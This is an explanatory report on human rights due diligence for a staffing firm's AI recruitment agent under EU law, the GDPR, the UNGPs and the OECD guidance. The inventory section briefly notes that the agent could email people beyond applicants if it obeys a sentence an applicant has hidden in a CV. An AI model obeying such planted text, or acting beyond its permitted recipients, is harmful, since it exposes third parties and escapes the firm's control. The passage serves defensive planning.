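Much of what the amended text leaves vague depends on guidelines that the European Commission has yet to adopt. The Commission opened a public consultation on 12 June 2026 and plans to adopt a set of guidelines in the first quarter of 2027, according to Covington's *European Commission Seeks Public Input on CSDDD Guidelines* (2026). The main guidelines are legally due by 26 July 2027, and others, including those on sharing information between companies, a year later. The consultation was originally due to close on 24 July, but the Commission seems to have extended it, since Eurosif (2026), which represents sustainable investors, gave the closing date as 14 August.

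The Commission's guidelines will not be binding, but they will shape what authorities expect (Linklaters, *EU CSDDD Commission consults on implementation guidelines*, 2026). The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB, 2026) asked the Commission to keep them firmly based on the UNGPs. That would let the staffing firm build one process for both the directive and the UNGPs. Details on software or recruitment may take longer, because the directive calls for sector-specific guidance but sets no date for it.

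The Commission must also publish voluntary model contract clauses by 26 July 2027. Many deployers will be partway through contracts with their harness providers by then, so a right to renegotiate once the clauses are published would be useful. Under Article 29, a company that uses the clauses can still be held liable under national law.

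## What AI and data protection law already requires

Unlike the due diligence laws, the EU AI Act and the GDPR apply to companies of nearly any size. If the staffing firm takes both laws seriously, it will have assessed the agent, put competent people in charge of it and monitored its operation. It will still have a lot to do under the UNGPs, because the two laws require little in the way of consulting applicants, using leverage over suppliers or repairing harm.

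### Recruitment is a high-risk use, from December 2027

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those intended for any use listed in its Annex III. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places agents that screen CVs, rank candidates and draft rejection emails under point 4(a) of that annex, which covers recruitment. The Act does not define agents, but an agent meets every part of its definition of an AI system.

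Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, a tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*).

The high-risk rules for recruitment were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. The transparency duties have still generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*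 (2026). If the agent chats with applicants, its provider must already design it so that applicants know they are dealing with AI.

A further exemption could last much longer. Under the amended Article 111, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system that is on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The preamble to the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This test is hard to apply to a system older than the rules, which has no such assessment. The Commission is still preparing guidelines on substantial modification,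 according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

A new model version that changes which applicants the agent rejects should count as a significant change. But the staffing firm and its harness provider both have a commercial reason to start before the deadline and then call every update minor, even though the UNGPs contain no such grace period.

### The deployer's duties

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the staffing firm, as a deployer, will have to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. If it also uses the agent to decide which of its own temps get an assignment, it must tell the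 temps and their representatives beforehand.

The firm's strongest duty applies when it has reason to think that the agent, used as instructed, may endanger people's fundamental rights. It must then inform the provider and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) and suspend use of the system. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a pattern of discriminatory rejections could be a serious incident, which the firm would have to report immediately.

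A deployer must keep the agent's automatically generated logs for at least six months, but this duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, and in the recruitment case the harness provider holds them. Six months is also much shorter than the five years or more that claimants will have to sue under the national laws implementing the CSDDD. The firm should negotiate access to the logs and a longer storage period in its contract, though data protection law will limit how much personal data it can justify keeping.

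A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the staffing firm, the limit is EUR 54 million, the same as under the CSDDD.

### When the deployer becomes the provider

If the harness provider sells its software for recruitment, the AI Act treats it as the "provider" of a high-risk system, with much heavier duties than the staffing firm. It must manage risks to fundamental rights throughout the system's life, write technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment before sale. The AI Act goes further here than the CSDDD, which does not cover the harness provider.

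Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, these duties can move to the staffing firm if it puts its own name or trademark on the agent, although a contract may allocate the duties differently. They can also move if the firm gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. For example, if the firm buys a general office agent and writes twenty pages of instructions for screening applicants, it has given the agent a high-risk purpose and becomes its provider, even though the model and software have not changed.

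The original provider must then cooperate. Since the 2026 amendment, this explicitly includes supplying enough documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the harness provider's terms could therefore leave the staffing firm to meet all the provider's duties without help.

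The Commission's draft guidelines may limit that tactic. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that a general-purpose system will count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. If a harness provider's terms forbid recruitment but its instructions explain how to connect a CV database, it may have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

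A deployer also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk. Turning off the step at which a recruiter approves each rejection could be such a modification. The harness provider probably remains the provider if it supplied a setting for this and assessed the agent with the step turned off, because it planned for the change. The deployer probably becomes the provider if it wrote its own code to bypass the step.

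### Who must assess fundamental rights

The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, set out in the European Commission's *Article 27*, resembles human rights due diligence. The deployer must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific harm they may suffer. It must also describe its human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including its complaint mechanisms, and send the results to the market surveillance authority.

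A private staffing firm generally does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under the EU AI Act. The duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price their life and health insurance. Gardhouse and colleagues also conclude that commercial employment systems fall outside the duty, although the Act classes them as high-risk. A staffing firm that finds work for unemployed people under a government contract could still be covered for that contract. Recital 96 of the Act lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services that private companies provide. It does not mention job placement, but the list is open-ended.

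Because of this boundary, a public hospital that screened its own applicants with the agent would have to assess the effect on their rights. Oddly, if the hospital paid the staffing firm to screen them, the firm would be the deployer, and probably nobody would have to do the assessment.

A firm can carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) voluntarily. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights wrote *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* mainly for public authorities, but any organisation can use it. The guide divides the assessment into five phases. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out the key elements for a model template.

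### What the GDPR adds

The AI Act leaves the GDPR almost unchanged under the amended Article 2(7), as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The GDPR matters more to the staffing firm for now because GDPR duties already apply.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It names systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with significant effects on them, so the staffing firm must do one. The assessment has to describe the processing, test whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to applicants and set out measures against them. A thorough assessment could cover most of what the firm does not have to do under Article 27 of the AI Act, apart from sending the results to an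 authority, because the GDPR's preamble counts discrimination among the risks and nearly everything a recruitment agent does to an applicant involves the applicant's data. Common practice is narrower. The law firm Freshfields describes the GDPR assessment as focused on personal data and the AI Act's version as broader, extending for example to freedom of expression and access to justice.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing with legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The firm can therefore let the agent send rejections by itself only if this is necessary for entering into a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented.

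The firm would probably rely on the necessity exception, since consent is a weak basis in hiring. European data protection authorities have accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automated shortlisting. But if a person spent three minutes on each of the firm's 200,000 applications, that would take 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time jobs. A company with 6,000 employees would struggle to show that this was impossible. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the exception to apply even where a human could have made the decision, which would greatly help the firm.

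A firm cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a recruiter approve automated rejections without reading them. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where lenders drew strongly on it. Even if an exception applies because the decision is necessary for a contract or the applicant explicitly consented, the applicant can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

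Criminal records need a separate legal check. Under Article 10 of the GDPR, a private company may process data on convictions only where EU or national law authorises it. In some countries, the staffing firm may therefore have to remove the background-check tool, however accurate its matching is.

Data protection law has also made it hard to test for discrimination, because it generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity, health or religion, though not on sex or age. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a of the AI Act has allowed, but not required, deployers as well as providers to use such data to detect and correct bias, if no other data will do. The conditions include pseudonymisation, deletion once the bias is corrected, and a ban on access by other parties. The ban on access is a problem for the staffing firm, because its agent runs on the harness provider's servers. The deletion rule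 also suits a single test better than repeated ones, as Gardhouse and colleagues argue about the similar rule for providers.

### Do fixed assessments suit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits agents poorly because a fundamental rights impact assessment is a "one-off or periodic exercise", while an agent's behaviour may keep changing. They make a similar point about data protection impact assessments, which work best when a company can say in advance what data it will process and why.

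A deployer must update its assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act when it considers any element out of date, and the GDPR requires a review when the risk changes. These changes can be hard to notice. When the developer replaces the model, the only change may be in the pattern of rejections, which the firm will find only if it measures that pattern.

Monitoring under Article 26 may not reveal a wrongful rejection, because the deployer has to monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use". Gardhouse and colleagues object that this makes the duty only as good as the instructions. Their objection is convincing in the recruitment case. Suppose the instructions tell the firm to check for error messages and watch the overall accuracy rate. A wrongful rejection produces no error message, since the agent has completed its task. If the agent wrongly rejects 1,000 of the 200,000 applicants and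 makes no other mistakes, its accuracy is 99.5%, which looks excellent. The duty to suspend use does not depend on the instructions, but it applies only once the firm has reason to suspect a problem, which is unlikely if the firm never looks for one.

They also find the deployer's duties too light for a company that chooses an agent's tools, permissions and operating environment. The provider must manage risks continuously, but only those it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Harm that comes from the deployer's own combination of instructions and tools may therefore be outside both companies' duties. Article 25 covers part of this gap by treating some deployers as providers, but a deployer can still create considerable risk with settings the provider planned for.

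Nannini and colleagues reach a starker conclusion, that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A harness provider can make most of this drift traceable by fixing the model version, recording every change to instructions and tools, and testing before each update. The conclusion is more worrying for agents that learn from their own past decisions, or whose model the developer updates without notice. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to list all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A deployer could usefully do the same, whatever the agent's legal classification.

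### What is left for human rights due diligence

| What the UNGPs expect | AI Act, for a private recruiter | GDPR | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy commitment (Principle 16) | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | Data protection policies where proportionate | A public commitment to all human rights, approved by senior management |
| Assessing harm (18) | No assessment | Impact assessment | Harm outside the processing of applicants' data, such as the treatment of data labellers |
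| Consultation (18) | No duty to consult applicants | Applicants' views "where appropriate" | Meaningful consultation with groups at risk |
| Acting on findings (19) | Human oversight, suspension of use | Measures against identified risks, limits on automated decisions | Priority for the most severe harms across the whole business |
| Leverage (19) | Reports to the provider | Contracts with companies that process data for the firm | Pressure on any business partner linked to harm |
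| Tracking (20) | Monitoring under the instructions, logs | Review when the risk changes | Indicators and feedback from affected people |
| Communication (21) | Notice to applicants and workers | Notice to applicants | Reporting on how the firm deals with severe risks |
| Remedy (22) | Explanation of a decision, complaint to an authority | Human review on request, correction, compensation claims | Remedy from the firm for the harm it identifies |

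Consultation is the clearest omission. Even for deployers that must do a fundamental rights impact assessment, the AI Act's preamble says only that they "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society. The GDPR requires a company to seek people's views where appropriate, which leaves room for the company to decide that doing so is not appropriate. The UNGPs also let consultation vary with a company's size and circumstances, but treat it as part of the assessment.

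The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of the models, tools and services it uses. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply, and since the 2026 amendment a breach can lead to a fine. This gives the harness provider strong leverage when it asks the model developer for test results. The staffing firm has no equivalent right while it remains a deployer. If the background-check company keeps returning strangers' convictions, the firm can report the problem or stop using the tool, but neither law requires it to press the company to change its matching rules.

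Remedy under the GDPR depends heavily on applicants coming forward to ask for an explanation, have a false record corrected, contest an automated decision or claim compensation for damage. If 1% of the 1,000 wrongly rejected people do so, the firm will hear from ten. Under Principle 22, a firm that finds it has caused the other 990 rejections should provide remedy for those too.

Britain has no general AI statute, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes existing British law as patchy and confused, with many regulators, no coordinating body and some people left without redress. The committee also thinks developers have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to prevent harm. Gardhouse and colleagues worry about the opposite problem in the EU, that the law requires too little of deployers.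 Both concerns can be valid, because the developer controls the model's behaviour and the deployer controls the agent's permissions. The committee called for an AI bill and a new regulator, but the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

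## Mapping what the agent can do and rating the harms

Under Principle 18 of the UNGPs, the staffing firm should look for every harm its agent could do to people's rights, which neither the AI Act nor the GDPR requires. It can start at a desk by listing what the agent is able to do, tracing each action to the people whose rights it could harm, and rating the harms to decide which to address first. Desk work misses things that only applicants know, so the firm still has to consult them, but it will ask better questions if it already has the list.

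Few companies seem to get this far. The UN Global Compact's *Responsible AI Navigator* cites a survey, published by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO in March 2026, in which 5% of companies conducted ethical impact assessments and 13% had a policy to ensure human oversight of AI. Some of the others may assess human rights under another heading, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

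### Listing what the agent can do

The OECD suggests that companies building or operating AI systems keep an up-to-date registry of them. Companies that only use AI should at least understand all the ways they use it, whether in human resources, marketing or procurement. An entry for a program that ranks CVs would need little more than a name, a supplier and a purpose. An agent needs a longer entry, because the same model can harm different people depending on which tools it has.

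| Entry | The recruitment agent | What the firm should find out |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Screens 200,000 applications a year and rejects each one or passes it on | Who can change the instructions |
| Tools | Email, the applicant database, the background-check service | Whether each tool only reads, or can also send, change and delete |
| Data | CVs, letters, results of checks | Which data the task really needs |
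| Memory | Any notes the harness keeps from one application to the next | What the notes contain and when the harness deletes them |
| Permissions | Sends rejections, orders checks | Which actions need a recruiter's approval |
| People it can act upon | Applicants, referees, anyone whose record or address it can reach | Which of them know about the agent |

The last two rows should record what the harness allows, even where the instructions are stricter. For example, a firm may instruct the agent to write only to applicants while the email tool accepts any address. The agent could still email someone else if the model misreads the instruction or obeys a sentence that an applicant has hidden in a CV. Until the firm restricts the tool, everyone with an email address belongs in the last row. The firm should copy the entries from the harness settings, because recruiters will describe what they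 use the agent for, which is usually much less than it can do.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) also recommends identifying alternatives, dependencies and exit options before deployment. Exit options belong in human rights due diligence because a firm that cannot recruit without its agent will be slow to suspend it after finding a harm.

### From actions to rights

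Nannini and colleagues propose linking each type of action to the kinds of impact it may have, then using those links to assess individual actions while the agent runs. They take the kinds of impact from HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its seven areas include privacy, accountability, and health and safety. These areas are too broad to show who might be harmed and how, so the firm should identify the particular rights at risk and the people who hold them.

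| Action | People whose rights it may harm | Rights most at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an application | Applicants | Work, non-discrimination |
| Ordering a background check | Applicants, strangers with the same name | Privacy, reputation |
| Writing to an employer to confirm dates | Applicants, the person who replies | Privacy, and work if a current employer learns of the application |
| Guessing facts that the application leaves out | Applicants, their relatives | Privacy, non-discrimination |
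| Keeping notes | Everyone the notes mention | Privacy |
| Choosing which cases recruiters see | Recruiters | Fair working conditions |

Many of the people in the middle column never agreed to deal with an agent. The stranger whose conviction was reported under an applicant's name may not know that the staffing firm exists. An applicant who mentions a sick parent to explain a gap in a CV also discloses information about the parent's health. The firm can hardly ask these people for consent, and few of them would know where to complain, so it has to look for the harm without their help.

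### What an agent adds

Some of these rows would apply to any hiring software. Agents also take actions, draw inferences, access and share data across services, and delegate tasks to other agents (Yang 2026, *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments*). Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) described these additions on a call organised by the Global Network Initiative, a membership body concerned with technology, privacy and free expression.

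When an agent acts on its own decisions, people may lose the chance to catch a mistake before it takes effect. If a ranking program scores an applicant too low, a recruiter can still read the CV, but if an agent also sends the rejection, the applicant receives it before anyone at the firm can catch the mistake.

An agent can infer personal information that nobody supplied. Yang cites research in which language models inferred location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles, even anonymised ones, with up to 85% accuracy. CVs are a different kind of text and 85% was the best result, but the figure allows a rough calculation. If the agent guessed one undisclosed fact about each of the 200,000 applicants and was right 85% of the time, it would hold 170,000 correct guesses and 30,000 wrong ones. A more accurate model would reduce the harm from false information but increase the harm to applicants'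 privacy.

Combining data weakens consent. Wisniak argued that permission given at the start may not cover what an agent accesses or does later. For example, an applicant who ticks a box for a background check has not clearly agreed to let the agent compare the result with an application from three years ago.

When agents delegate tasks to other systems, harms become hard to find by examining any one system. The OECD warns that two AI systems that are benign alone may become more harmful if they can interact without guardrails. Suppose a scheduling agent offers interviews at a day's notice, and the screening agent treats an unanswered offer as a lack of interest. Each rule is defensible, but together they screen out applicants who work shifts or look after small children. The inventory should therefore record which other systems read the agent's output or give it tasks.

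An agent's behaviour can also change as it works. Nannini and colleagues describe how conversation logs, records of tool use and user feedback may feed back into the system as input for later tasks, as documents that the agent searches, or as training data. If the agent notes that clients rarely hire people from a certain training centre, and reads that note a month later, it may start to apply a rule that nobody wrote. ECNL concludes that due diligence has to continue, and be repeated, for as long as the system is in use.

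Agents' uses range from booking haircuts to probing government systems, so Wisniak argued for assessing risk by specific use and sector. She singled out policing and immigration enforcement because authorities there often use the most autonomous systems on people with little power to object. Recruitment is a milder case, but applicants who receive only a rejection email are also poorly placed to object.

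### Which uses to escalate, and when to look again

A company with dozens of AI uses cannot trace every action of every system. Where in-depth assessment of everything is not feasible, the OECD suggests a questionnaire for all new AI systems, with any that show signs of high risk going on to closer assessment. It does not supply the questions. For agents, these five would catch most of what matters:

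- Does the system influence access to a job, credit, education or an essential service?
- Can it act on a person without anyone's approval?
- Does it handle or infer sensitive facts?
- Can it reach people who have never dealt with the company?
- Does it exchange data or tasks with other AI systems?

One "yes" should be enough for an agent to go forward. If the company adds up points instead, four reassuring answers can outweigh a bad one. The recruitment agent goes forward on the first question, and the OECD also lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. An agent that only books meeting rooms would probably get five noes.

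The questionnaire's weakness is that it applies only to new systems. A year later, the room-booking agent might gain access to staff calendars, including medical appointments, without anyone regarding it as new. The OECD expects companies to repeat the initial scoping regularly and after significant changes, such as entering a new country, restructuring, taking on new business relationships or facing new laws. Most of these are changes in the company, but an agent can become more dangerous without the company changing.

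An opinion piece from GARP, an association of risk managers, has a better list for agents, in which a change in tool authority, data access, objective, deployment environment or degree of autonomy counts as a change in the agent's power and needs fresh authorisation. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* adds a material change of model or provider. The firm should also add complaints and incidents, since one false criminal match is a reason to look for others.

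These triggers could fire every week if the firm keeps adjusting its instructions, and a full assessment each time would take up the time of the staff who are supposed to fix the harms. Usually the firm can redo only the rows that the change affects. If the agent may now telephone referees, the firm has to reconsider only whom the agent can reach and what it might reveal to them. If the agent starts to propose wages, its task has changed and the firm should redo the whole assessment. Growing memory is harder to handle because no single event triggers a review. The firm could have someone read what the agent has stored at set intervals, perhaps every three months.

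### Severity before likelihood

Under Principle 14, the severity of a harm depends on its scale (gravity), scope (reach) and irremediable character (how far it can be undone), as the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Information Note Climate Change and UNGPs* restates. Likelihood, the estimated chance that the harm will occur, is a separate factor.

The OECD's examples distinguish these factors. An AI system that determines the length of prison sentences can do harm of great scale. Biased recommendations that lead a welfare service to cancel aid for thousands of families cause harm of wide scope. A chatbot that recommends self-harm to one user affects only that user, but the harm may be impossible to undo. The OECD also notes that severity depends on context. Rejection by an agency that fills most of the warehouse jobs in a town is worse than rejection by one of fifty agencies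 in a city.

Like the OECD, the UN Global Compact's *Risks and opportunities from emerging technologies for human rights* advises companies to rank risks by severity and likelihood together. Principle 24, which Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 24* reproduces, puts severity first and doesn't mention likelihood.

Severity is rated before likelihood because an unlikely harm is just as serious for the person it happens to, and the company estimating the likelihood is not the one that will suffer the harm. The estimate is also often the least reliable number available. A company that deployed its agent a few months ago has no record to show how often a rare failure occurs.

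Taken literally, though, the rule would put a one-in-a-billion disaster ahead of discrimination that happens every day. Under a workable reading, companies use likelihood to decide which harms are credible enough to list, then rank those harms by severity, and can use likelihood again to separate harms of similar severity.

### Two harms and a misleading ranking

Suppose the staffing firm finds two harms. The first affects a group of 40,000 applicants, such as those over a certain age. The agent forwards 21% of this group, compared with 30% of the other 160,000 applicants. At 30%, it would have forwarded 12,000 people from the group instead of 8,400, a difference of 3,600. With one job for every 20 people forwarded, the group loses about 180 jobs a year. A gap like this doesn't by itself prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in ways that matter for the work, so assume the firm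 has checked and the agent is at fault.

The second harm is a data exposure. The firm estimates a 1% chance each year that all 200,000 applicants' background checks will become public, or an expected 2,000 people affected a year. The biased screening therefore ranks first by expected number of people affected, at 3,600.

| | Biased screening | Exposed background checks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected people a year | 3,600 | 2,000 |
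| Scale | Loss of about a 1-in-20 chance of a job, because of a protected characteristic | Addresses and any convictions become public |
| Scope | 3,600 people, or 30% of those in the group who should have got through | Nobody, or 200,000 people |
| Irremediability | The firm can reconsider people until clients fill the jobs | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Likelihood | Already happening | About 1% a year, by a rough estimate |

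The figure of 2,000 is an average over many years in which no records are exposed and the rare year in which all of them are. If the yearly odds stay the same, the chance of at least one exposure over ten years is nearly 10%.

The comparison also gives a lost chance and a published record equal weight. If the firm counts lost jobs instead, the first harm falls from 3,600 to 180 and the ranking reverses, although nothing has changed for any applicant. The ranking also depends heavily on the 1% risk estimate. At 1.8% the two harms are equal, and no staffing firm can reliably tell a 1% risk from one of 1.8%.

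The exposure ranks first in severity because of its scope and because the firm could not undo it. Of the 200,000 people affected, those whose checks came back clean might be little more than annoyed, while those with an old conviction could lose a job or a home. Even if only 2% of the checks contained a conviction, 4,000 people would suffer lasting harm.

The firm still can't leave the biased screening until later. Under the commentary on Principle 24, the severity order applies in the absence of specific legal guidance, and discrimination law already forbids the unequal treatment. The harm also becomes harder to repair each week as clients fill the jobs. Recruiters and data security staff can work on the two problems at the same time, so the firm can save the ranking for lesser harms that compete for the same people and money. For those, the OECD expects a credible process with time-bound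 targets and suggests publishing the reasons for the order.

### What tests of models can tell a deployer

Researchers have begun to score models on human rights by asking several models a fixed set of questions and grading the answers. A deployer might hope to skip some of the mapping and rating by choosing a model with a good score.

*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,124 questions written to cover all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration. An answer counted as "misaligned" if it contradicted or undermined the relevant right. The misaligned rate was 11.2% for ChatGPT, 35.8% for Gemini and 42.1% for Grok. Fanar, a Qatari model, had the lowest rate at 10.2%, but another 12.5% of its responses were refusals, evasions or otherwise impossible to grade.

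The models rarely rejected a right outright. More often they set it aside in practice, citing efficiency or risk management. Asked to simulate a system that gives work to the most productive people, all four models did so without mentioning free choice, equal pay or dignity. This is relevant to recruiters, as is the finding that ChatGPT did worse on the right to work than on other social and economic rights.

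The rates have limitations. The same two researchers wrote the questions and graded the answers, although they agreed on 82% of the 270 answers they cross-checked. Raad and colleagues describe the results as a stress test, with questions more confrontational than those in ordinary use. OpenAI, Google and xAI have since released newer models.

Instructions can matter more than the choice of model. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and rated their answers from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). The study then added a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the question, casting the model as a defender of either individual rights or government authority. Switching between these prompts moved the average score in English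 by 3.10 points, out of a possible 4. Without a system prompt, Google's Gemma 3 was among the models least willing to endorse restrictions, at 2.27. When the prompt favoured government authority, it came close to 5, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4.

The staffing firm's instructions to its agent are also a system prompt. If they stress clients' productivity above everything else, scores that researchers obtained without them may not apply. Scores can also vary by language. GPT-3.5, an old model, scored 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi on the same scenarios. All the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, which include the right to work, more readily than limits on civil and political rights. Samway and colleagues studied governments, so the results don't show how a model would treat a job applicant, but they are a reason to test the agent with the firm's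 own instructions and in every language its applicants use.

*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tests legal reasoning instead of values. The pilot covers only the right to water. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 scored between 51% and 58% overall, and did poorly at identifying what kind of violation a scenario contained. Parts of the scoring are unreliable, since two people who graded a sample of the proposed remedies agreed hardly more often than they would have by chance. Still, the scores are a reason not to let a model fill in the table of actions and rights without a person checking it.

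*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) describes the test closest to a real deployment. The test began with a specific use, writing headlines for political news. Five models wrote headlines for articles about a politician's false claim about Haitian immigrants. Claude Sonnet 3.7 left the claim uncorrected least often, in 13.8% of its headlines, compared with 24.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. But 72.8% of those uncorrected Claude headlines mentioned the immigrants' ethnicity, the highest rate of the five models. A newsroom that chose a model only by how often it left the claim uncorrected would have missed this problem.

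Raman and colleagues measured indicators of scale, scope and likelihood, but left remediability out of the metrics because it depends on the person or organisation using the model. An editor can correct a headline before publication, and a recruiter who reads every proposed rejection can overturn a mistaken one. If an agent sends the rejections itself, nobody has that chance, even if the model is the same. The researchers say that metrics alone are not claims about human rights risk, and the two harms at the staffing firm show why. None of these tests measured how many people from each group get through a firm's own screening, so none would have found the missing 3,600. The danger of exposure depends mainly on where the harness provider stores the background checks and who can open them. Switching to the best-scoring model would not change where the 200,000 checks are stored.

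## Assessing impacts with the people affected

The staffing firm may not know that some warehouse applicants share a phone with relatives and so often see a one-day interview offer too late. To find such problems, a company can carry out a human rights impact assessment (HRIA), in which a team studies one product or activity, questions the people it affects and recommends changes. Routine due diligence is ongoing, whereas an HRIA has a start date, a team and usually a report.

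### How an assessment runs

The Danish Institute for Human Rights publishes a toolkit that divides a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) into five phases: planning and scoping, data collection, impact analysis, mitigation, and reporting and evaluation, according to a summary by International Women in Mining. The institute's guide to the first phase for digital products, *Phase 1* (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020), advises the team to look at the product, the human rights situation where people will use it, the people and organisations concerned, and the decisions the assessment needs to inform.

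Companies can easily overlook which decisions are still open when they consult the people affected. If a staffing firm has already signed a three-year contract for an AI agent and stopped recruiters from reviewing rejections, interviews with applicants can lead only to repairs. The assessment team should therefore list the open choices in its terms of reference, the document that sets the assessment's purpose and scope, and leave room there for harms that nobody expected.

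A team without local knowledge may fail to recognise some harms. Kernell and Veiberg describe a study in which University of Connecticut researchers interviewed 15 human rights defenders in Guatemala about online abuse. Attackers called indigenous defenders "terrorists", a word that recalls the state's genocidal campaign against indigenous people in the 1980s. Facebook left such posts up because they didn't mention ethnicity. An AI recruitment agent could make a similar mistake with the name of a school or neighbourhood, which may reveal an applicant's origin to local people but not to a developer abroad.

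Kernell and Veiberg recommend an assessment team that is independent of the company, partly because its findings make the company's own human rights staff more persuasive in internal arguments. To assess an agent, the team also needs someone who can read the harness settings and logs, so that it doesn't have to rely on managers' descriptions of the agent.

In the second phase, the team collects evidence first-hand, in person or online, from users, other affected people and especially vulnerable groups, as the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Data Collection and Context Analysis* explains. It then compares the evidence with human rights standards and rates the severity of each harm. The company should give each resulting action an owner and a deadline, publish the findings with its response, and check later whether the actions worked. It should also tell the people it interviewed what it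 changed, because they are the most likely to notice whether anything changed.

### When an assessment is worth the time

The Danish Institute recommends human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) for digital products, particularly where people face severe risks, because these products change quickly and often reach very many people, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Danish Institute for Human Rights publishes guidance for businesses*. Companies in the Global Network Initiative (GNI) have also been asking when they need an HRIA and when ordinary due diligence is enough, which was one of the reasons for the call that Yang reported in December 2026.

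A workable test for when to consult affected people is whether a severe harm is possible and they know something about it that the company doesn't. By this test, the staffing firm would consult applicants before the agent first screens a real applicant, and again before letting it send rejections without a recruiter's approval. The firm usually wouldn't consult them about a routine model update, because applicants can't say how a new model version will behave. The firm learns that by running old applications through the new version and comparing the decisions.

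### The Council of Europe's method

The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), known as HUDERIA, starts from an AI system instead of a company's activities. A committee of the Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted it in November 2024. It has four elements: an analysis of the system's context and risks, engagement with stakeholders, a detailed impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. Periodic reviews follow for as long as the system is in use.

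| | HRIA, as the Danish Institute describes it | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A company's project, product or service | An AI system and its setting |
| Harms covered | Harms to human rights | Harms to human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Consultation | A main source of evidence | An optional step, in proportion to the risk |
| Ranking of harms | By severity | By severity and probability |
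| Low-risk systems | The company decides whether to commission an assessment | An early triage can end the process |
| Legal force | None | None |

HUDERIA's most useful addition is a set of "zero questions" about whether to use AI at all. The staffing firm would have to ask whether its existing process could do the job with less risk, whether the agent's effects would be fair across groups, and whether it has enough people to manage the risks. HUDERIA also has team members consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. For example, a team of graduates in permanent jobs might well miss how three short agency contracts in a year affect a CV.

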